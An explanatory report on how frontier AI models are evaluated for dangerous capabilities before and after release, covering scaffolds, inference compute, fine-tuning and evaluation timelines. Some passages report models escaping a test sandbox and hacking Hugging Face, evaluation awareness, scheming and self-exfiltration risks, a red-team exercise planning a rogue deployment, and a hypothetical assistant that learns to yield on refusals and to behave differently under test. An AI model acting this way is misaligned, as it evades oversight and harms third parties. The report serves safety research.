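# Testing AI models once before release and testing them repeatedly afterwards

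## What is tested, and at which points in a model's life

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The usual concerns are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that speeds up AI research with little human help. A structured test of this kind is called an evaluation. A release test, also called pre-deployment testing, is an evaluation run shortly before a company offers a model to the public. Since 2023, most company policies and government testing have focused on release tests.

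After a model is released, its developer updates it, other firms build products on it, and users learn to get more out of it. Many researchers therefore want developers to test models again after release. Some also want developers to run the first tests before their own staff start using a model.

### From training to withdrawal

In pre-training, the first stage of a model's life, the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such data well. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each success makes similar behaviour more likely. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can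 test as well as the finished model.

Staff then begin to use the model inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats this as a separate stage between research and release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model runs during research in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet connection. Once staff use it for everyday work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from one stage to the next.

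Release gives outsiders access to the model. Many frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send it requests. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A developer can monitor how a model on its own servers is used, quickly change its safeguards or shut it off, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines.

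After release, the developer may add web search, let the model take in longer documents, or allow customers to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Firms that buy access add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for trying something, reading the result and trying again. Tools, prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning are all called post-training enhancements because they make a trained model more capable without a new full training run. A firm's customers may therefore be using a more capable system than the one tested before release.

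A model is usually withdrawn when a newer one replaces it, but withdrawal can also be sudden. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, described how two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, not for technical or business reasons. Withdrawal also does not remove every risk, because the weights remain on the developer's servers and could be stolen, as the nonprofit evaluator METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

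### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do when evaluators try hard to get the most out of it, an effort called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a format the institute uses extensively, the capture-the-flag task. Evaluators hide a "flag" in a target computer system and give the model a scaffold with suitable tools. The model has to find the flag, often through a long chain of steps, and software can score the attempt. Biology is harder to test this way because nobody can safely ask a model to help make a real weapon. Evaluators there sometimes run an uplift study, in which they set people a harmless stand-in task, give some of them the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, and compare the results.

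Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as refusal training, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and checks on who holds an account. To test them, evaluators act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has an in-house system that generates attacks automatically, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company runs it against its most advanced models before release. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

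Behaviour tests, which developers often call alignment tests, examine what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI measures a new model's tendencies by replaying records of past work sessions with Codex, its coding assistant, using the new model. It also tests for particular failures, such as bypassing a security restriction that blocks a task.

Safeguards can interfere with capability tests. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, its safeguards have worked, but the evaluator still does not know whether it could have given a correct explanation. For this reason OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In behaviour tests, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.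 OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this evaluation awareness and whether fixed tests match real conditions.

### How a score becomes a decision

A release gate is a rule that a developer may not release a model until the model has passed the release test or adequate safeguards are in place. The developer first writes down a threshold, a level of capability it considers dangerous. It then measures the model's capabilities, uses the result to work out which safeguards the model needs, checks that they work, and decides whether to release the model.

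OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

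These thresholds are described in words, so someone has to judge whether a test score means a model has reached them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, explains how companies do this. The method that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, the evaluators can usually stop there. If it does not, they can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts believe novices would need to make a weapon but lack. Laboratory technique is the standard example. If they can no longer find a bottleneck that the model leaves in place, they can simulate the threat. Novices work through a stand-in for its core steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators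 measure how much more often those with the model succeed. In practice, companies may use these methods in parallel or go back and forth between them.

OpenAI records the findings in two documents, described in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections and the evidence that they work. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, estimates the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, under the oversight of a board committee. The people who decide whether a model has passed therefore also want to release it. This is a large part of the case for outside evaluators, which are bodies other than the developer that test its models or review its evidence.

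OpenAI's model Astra shows how a test result can set conditions on release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI ran more evaluations and concluded two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did reach it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended targets and without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at this level. OpenAI could release it only after putting stronger safeguards in place.

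A gate of this kind depends on a roughly accurate measurement. Since a test can miss part of what a model can do, a careful developer also keeps a safety margin between the measured capability and the level it regards as dangerous.

### How the release gate became standard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in that first version to pause development as well as deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

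Governments built testing bodies over the same period. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, has been assembling its evaluation team since November 2023. It began testing models before release in cooperation with the companies. It also signed a memorandum with its US counterpart (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and started joint testing. Neither arrangement amounted to a licence. The UK institute considered the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

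At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents.

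In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and moved away from its original promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This collective problem is real, but the policy's limits are now looser than they were in 2023. The rewrite also introduced published Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says quantify risk across all its deployed models, so an older model that is still in use comes back under review.

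### What "continuous evaluation" can mean

People who call for continuous evaluation may mean quite different practices, and a company can adopt one while neglecting the rest.

Testing after release can mean re-testing a public model on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed anything unusual. Microsoft's framework, for example, commits the company to running a first-line assessment of the models it covers at least every six months, to keep track of progress in fine-tuning and tools.

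Repeated testing can also mean re-testing after a trigger, which is an event or measured change that obliges someone to test again. OpenAI's framework covers any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply after the change. The AI Security Institute adds triggers outside the developer's control, such as someone else releasing a better agent framework or discovering a new way around safeguards.

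Live monitoring means collecting evidence from a model's actual use, without putting test questions to it. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons work or the copying of its models, and for misbehaviour by the models themselves. The reviewers can combine evidence from several accounts, which 日本時事新聞 reports as an advantage of working after the fact. But monitoring will not reveal a dangerous ability that no user has yet drawn out.

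### Testing before staff use

All of these practices take place either before or after release. A fourth option is to test a model before the company's own staff use it, which is easy to overlook when the argument is about release.

METR argued in January 2025 that testing just before release is enough for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but can come too late for powerful AI models, which can harm the public while still inside the company. Someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company's control. METR asked developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That April, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies also test at this point for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues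 its own aims, and test whether they could control a model that schemes.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no release test would have applied to it. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) lists Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI among the companies whose systems hacked third parties while being tested, so models also need to be contained during tests.

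OpenAI now requires tests of a model's behaviour, and of how easily monitors can follow what it is doing, before staff may use it outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, addresses an earlier stage, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. METR, an outside organisation, has been examining the same stage. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing an evil Claude and working out how to get away with launching a rogue AI deployment.

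Early testing also has limits. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and the safeguards that will protect the public may not exist yet. METR called the release test likely necessary but insufficient.

Each additional test takes staff time and computing power, so whether it is worth running depends on what it finds that the other tests cannot. A re-test that returns the same score as the release test may reassure people, but it reveals no new danger. Live monitoring can detect a real attack, but only after it has begun, so a re-test that gave warning a month earlier would be more useful. A test before staff start using the model is justified if it catches a danger that would otherwise have caused harm before the release test.

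## How a released model becomes more capable without retraining

A re-test can reveal a new danger only if something has changed since the release test. Most released models keep the same weights between official updates, so the change usually comes from the tools and software around them, or from users who can afford more computing power for each task.

Researchers have found that the same model's capabilities vary greatly with its set-up. They know much less about how far a given model improves in the months after its release, which a developer needs to know to decide how often to retest it.

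### Five kinds of post-training enhancement

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how much post-training enhancements improve a model's capabilities. They collected published results and sorted the techniques into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Their examples come from the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the numbers are out of date. Developers have since built many of these techniques into the products they release, so applying them again would not produce the same gains.

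A released model can become more capable by learning to use tools. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can learn to call a calculator, and one with outdated knowledge can learn to search the web. To make WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, researchers recorded people answering questions with a web browser and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. The fine-tuning took about 0.01% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

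Prompting changes only the text that goes into the model. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include the reasoning, and the model writes out its steps before it answers. Neither method needs training, but the model has to read or write more text, so each answer takes more computation.

A scaffold organises a model's work on a longer task. LATS, a scaffold in the survey, asks the model for several possible next actions and tries them out, for instance by running the model's code. It then prompts the model to reflect on what failed and continues from the most promising attempt. With LATS, GPT-3.5 scored higher on the coding test HumanEval than its successor GPT-4 did with basic prompting.

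A model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it once in a hundred tries, so it helps to generate many answers and choose among them. The user can submit the most common answer or train a second model, called a verifier, to predict which answer is correct. In one experiment on math word problems, a model with 6 billion weights and a verifier outscored a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights and no verifier.

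Better data can also improve fine-tuning. Standard text-cleaning software often strips out mathematical symbols, but Minerva, a model for maths and science, was fine-tuned on scientific papers with the symbols kept in. In another project, researchers had a model write coding puzzles and solutions, ran the solutions, and fine-tuned the model on the ones that worked.

### Converting the gain into training computation

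Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the number of times more training computation that would give the same improvement as the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of computation C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
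2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Strictly, all the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no smaller amount of training computation could have produced the same score.

In a hypothetical example, a model trained with 10²³ operations scores 40% on a maths test, and 55% with a calculator. Without a calculator, a model of the same family needs 5 × 10²³ training operations to score 55%, so the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on this test is 5.

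One real example is Toolformer, a small language model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuning added roughly 0.1%. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, some 20 times as many. Toolformer still outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to multiplying its training computation by more than 20. On question answering, it beat a model trained with about 7 times its computation. It did not improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translator, so its gain there was 1.

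Often no larger model has the same score as the enhanced one. Davidson and colleagues then either give a lower bound, as they do for Toolformer, or assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. In one of their examples, researchers trained a verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, where earlier verifiers had learned only from the final answer. This raised the score on a maths test by 8 percentage points. Using roughly 200 times as much training computation had raised it by 20 points, so the new verifier's gain was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much. The same method gives a gain equivalent to about 400 times as much training computation for LATS on a question-answering test, but this estimate rests on only two data points, and Davidson and colleagues call it very uncertain.

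The table gives at least one example of each kind, with the estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
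| LATS | Scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Verifier | Choosing among solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Cleaner scientific text | Data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Data | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Their one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training. In 2023 the computation for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, which only a few organisations could pay, but thousands of people could afford to improve an existing model. A developer that tests its own model before release cannot know all the improvements that other people will make to it.

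The numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose tests that made their own technique look good. In the chain-of-thought comparison, the largest model had received too little training for its size, which made the technique look more valuable than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found smaller gains. A very high ratio can also mean only that extra training does little to improve results on that test. For many scaffolds, no ratio can be calculated because the model cannot attempt the task without the scaffold.

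A calculator that gives a model a gain of 20 on arithmetic helps only with sums, whereas 20 times the training would improve almost everything the model does. A narrow enhancement can still be dangerous if it applies to a dangerous field. For example, the survey mentions an agent that connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware and carried out chemical syntheses.

Nobody knew how the gains from different enhancements combined. Two enhancements with gains of 10 each would have a combined gain of 100 if their effects multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the true figure was much lower, but few studies had reported results for enhancements both separately and together. They recommended that evaluators use the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and keep a safety margin for enhancements others might add later.

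### What scaffolds are worth in 2026

Scaffolds have become far more elaborate since 2023. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied their effect using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The leaderboard typically runs a model on each benchmark in two scaffolds, a general-purpose one in which the model acts by writing Python code and one designed for that benchmark.

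In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the fall in the price of AI at a fixed level of performance, which they estimate at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold reduction would otherwise take about two years.

They also asked whether the model or the scaffold accounts for more of the variation in accuracy. A regression on cost and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation, and adding the scaffold's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's. This is a preliminary analysis of a fairly small dataset, carried out by Claude Opus under their guidance, and most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the common practice of reporting a score as a property of the model.

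A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, the specialised scaffold improved some models and made others worse. An evaluator therefore cannot measure a new scaffold's benefit on one model and assume that other models will gain the same amount.

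This study compares scaffolds at a single point in time, and Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to tell whether scaffolds have improved over time. Some of the difference may be between good and mediocre scaffolds that were both available when the model came out. If so, a better release test would have found the missing capability, and no re-test was needed. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a specialised scaffold may fit its own benchmark too closely to be much use elsewhere.

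*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, which gave five models the same questions and three attempts at each. It tested three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, reads the result and acts again in a simple loop. In the second, the model first writes a plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

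The 28-point difference leaves out attempts affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those attempts count as failures, the gap for Opus shrinks to 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor, so the comparison partly measures the tools. For GPT-5.5, the largest difference between scaffolds on the harder questions was only 6 points.

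On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Developers therefore can't assume that this dependence will disappear as models improve.

### Paying for more computation per answer

A model can also do more when a user lets it work longer. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because long runs are expensive. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

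The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular tested how much a larger token budget helps models with cybersecurity tasks. According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the highest budget cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A lone attacker can easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for several runs of every task.

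Larger token budgets also raise estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

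The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and let them work well past the usual token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. It was only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test whose usual limit is already generous, and there was almost no gain on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

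The FrontierMath average is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the results varied widely between models. Some of the gains may also be larger than an ordinary user would get. In half of the runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and the model could keep trying until it succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. This feedback isn't available for a question nobody can answer yet, but it is available to someone trying to break into a computer, because the attack either works or fails. This is one reason to take the cybersecurity results seriously.

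It is uncertain how far the gains continue. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported no plateau for seven models released up to February 2026. In the later data that McFadyen and colleagues used, two of the five models tested on The Last Ones levelled off. They were the oldest, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which was already completing most of the steps.

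An evaluator can discover much of this before release by paying for longer runs. Re-testing later is useful because prices fall. AISI points out that as tokens become cheaper, more people can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive. An attack that cost too much to be worthwhile in January may be worthwhile by December, even though the model's weights have not changed. Newer models also tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a budget cap that hid little of a model's ability in one year's tests can hide much more in the next.

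### Whether developers have already found the gains

One objection is that developers have a strong commercial incentive to build good scaffolds. If they test a model in the best one available, outsiders should find few capabilities that the developers missed.

METR's results give the objection some support. METR normally uses two fairly simple scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares them with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in ReAct as in Claude Code, which came out ahead in 50.7% of the statistical resamples. GPT-5 did slightly better in Triframe than in Codex, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

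There are also signs that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds has shrunk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agents anyone had built, on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems. In late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed. AISI cannot say whether scaffolds now matter less, the test has become too easy, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with the newest models.

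On the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, a model's score differs modestly between scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own standard scaffold. For Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable, the gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 is less than 3 points. However, scores are already so high that they leave little room for a bigger gap. Three models had scored above 85% in Terminus 2 by October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and the firm has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

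The previous version of the same benchmark had more headroom, and its results count against the objection. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (2026), a post on a personal blog, cites leaderboard entries in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 74.7% in a scaffold called Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in the open-source ForgeCode. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview shows a similar pattern, with 47.8% in Google's official run and 65.2% in an open-source scaffold called Dirac, according to ComputeLeap's *Harness Leaderboards Are the New Model Leaderboards*. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of the whole leaderboard, concludes that picking the best scaffold improves scores about as much as picking the best model.

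These results do not necessarily contradict METR's. METR showed that the developers' scaffolds were no better than simple ones, which leaves open whether a third party could beat both. METR's tasks also run without human involvement, while Claude Code and Codex mostly serve people who check the work as it proceeds. A team that builds a scaffold for a public benchmark can adjust it until the score goes up, so some of the 17 or 24 points in the leaderboard entries would probably disappear on unfamiliar tasks. But I don't expect all of them to disappear, and the objection holds only if the remainder is close to zero.

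Relying on a single test before release assumes that evaluators use the developer's best scaffold and that nobody will invent a better one afterwards. Commercial incentives do not guarantee either.

### The same model, measured again later

The most direct evidence would come from testing a model at release, then testing the same unchanged model months later with the best tools available by then. A few cases come close to this.

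LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, kept OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex fixed and changed the scaffold around it, including the instructions, the tools and the code that runs between the model's actions. Zhang (2026), in *LangChain Jumps 25 Spots on AI Benchmark Without Changing the Model*, reports that the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. The report appeared in mid-February, about two months after the model's release in December 2025. If the result holds up, an outside company gained almost 14 points in that time. However, this is LangChain's own result on a public benchmark, and the gain is measured against its earlier scaffold, not the best one then available.

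Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the research organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. Many models scored higher afterwards, according to gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which attributes the jump to the improved test set-up. On this reading, the models could have achieved the higher scores all along, and the earlier tests had underestimated them. Anyone who relied on the first score to judge whether a model was safe to release would have underestimated what it could do, just as if the model had improved after release.

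Older evidence also shows that a model with a good scaffold can outperform a newer model without a comparable one. LATS lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on a coding test, but only because GPT-4 lacked a comparable scaffold. On SWE-bench, AISI found that each new model in a minimal scaffold scored below the best agent built on the previous generation. A company that assumes last year's model is safely outclassed may therefore be overlooking what people have since built around it.

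All these cases concern programming. Cybersecurity is similar enough to programming that comparable gains there would be unsurprising, and the experiments with larger budgets support that. The evidence for biology is much thinner. The cases show that a score can rise by ten or more points after release, but not how often or how quickly that happens, because none involved testing an unchanged model for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

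### Effects on safe behaviour

New software around a model can also affect how safely it behaves. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

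ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold made almost no difference to the safety score on average, with effects within the 2-percentage-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among separate copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points. The score fell because many of the questions were multiple-choice and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it divided up the work, so the copies were answering an open question. In a separate experiment, switching the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points with the scaffold unchanged.

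The averages also hide large changes in individual models' scores. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. A company that puts a model into a new scaffold should therefore test that combination, even if the scaffold looked harmless with another model.

The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Gundlach and colleagues' findings look very different, but they had already accounted for differences between benchmarks, and they studied long tasks in which a scaffold supplies tools the model needs. Most of Gringras's questions can be answered in one go. The results also provide little evidence about weapons or cyberattacks, since none of the four benchmarks tests for those. Gringras built most of the experiment's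 software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent team to repeat the experiment.

### When the weights themselves change

Fine-tuning after release raises a more serious problem for safeguards, because a customer who fine-tunes a model changes the same weights the developer adjusted to make it refuse dangerous requests. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses that nothing inside the network separates the weights that make a model safe from those that make it capable. Training for an unrelated purpose could therefore erode the refusals. The article bases this argument on how neural networks store what they learn and gives no measurements.

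Fine-tuning could plausibly remove a released model's refusals without removing its skills. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from fine-tuning that used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training, so a small amount of additional training can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI also tests capabilities on a version that almost never refuses, which shows that a model can lose its refusals and keep its skills. The results of a refusal test done before release may therefore not apply to a customer's version. Filters and account checks can still catch some of the misuse, but only while the model runs on the developer's own servers.

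When customers fine-tune a model, each round produces a version that someone can test. A model with continual learning would update its weights while people were using it, so it would have no such separate versions. The memory features in today's chatbots leave the weights unchanged and store notes or documents for the model to read, which the developer can delete if they cause trouble. If a model learns something harmful through changes to its weights, nobody yet has a reliable way to remove it.

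Oxford AIGI illustrates the danger with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object, usually with good reason, when it refuses a request, and it gradually learns to give in. It may also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one. By then the original test results no longer describe the model accurately. Constant testing would not fully solve this, because the model could learn from the tests too.

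Business demand for assistants that remember corrections and keep up with new software creates commercial pressure to build them. In January 2026, however, Oxford AIGI judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. Fine-tuning by customers is the more immediate concern because it is already on sale.

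## What a test just before release can and cannot show

Better scaffolds and cheaper computation can make a release test out of date within months. The test also has other weaknesses on the day evaluators run it. Later tests may share these, which matters when choosing between testing once and testing repeatedly.

### What the release test does well

A bad test result just before release can delay or block a launch the developer wants, and the developer can still change the model before the public uses it. The AI Security Institute notes that developers can strengthen their safeguards once testers report which attacks got through. Making the same fix after release can't undo what users have already done with the model, and for an open-weight model the fix may be impossible.

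OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes some of the safeguards the company added to Astra before its launch on 3 September 2026 because of the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity and other risks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk. It also set up automatic monitoring that checks for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer.

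Before release, testers can also get versions of a model that the public never sees. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio, which studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra that almost never refuses, with OpenAI's filters switched off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who get no access before release have to use the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may keep evaluators from collecting enough answers for a sound result.

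Even critics of relying on release tests want to keep them. METR accepts that they can prevent many harms caused by outside users, such as cybercrime committed through a company's API or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in scheming, observed in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outside evaluators now usually take part in these tests, although two years earlier it was very uncertain whether the practice would catch on.

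### Days instead of weeks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as the minimum for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, including only two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days where they used to get weeks. Several testers often share one connection to the model, and its use is capped, so they quickly run out of requests.

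According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less can try basic prompts and public benchmarks. They usually have no time to design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or re-run tests that failed.

The AI Security Institute has published estimates of how long its tests take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests in which staff tailor the elicitation to the model and invent new attacks take one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which use full teams of expert attackers and sometimes include an uplift study, can take several weeks. The institute moves on to the heavier tests when the lighter ones produce worrying results, so a three-day testing period can end before anyone has followed up on those results.

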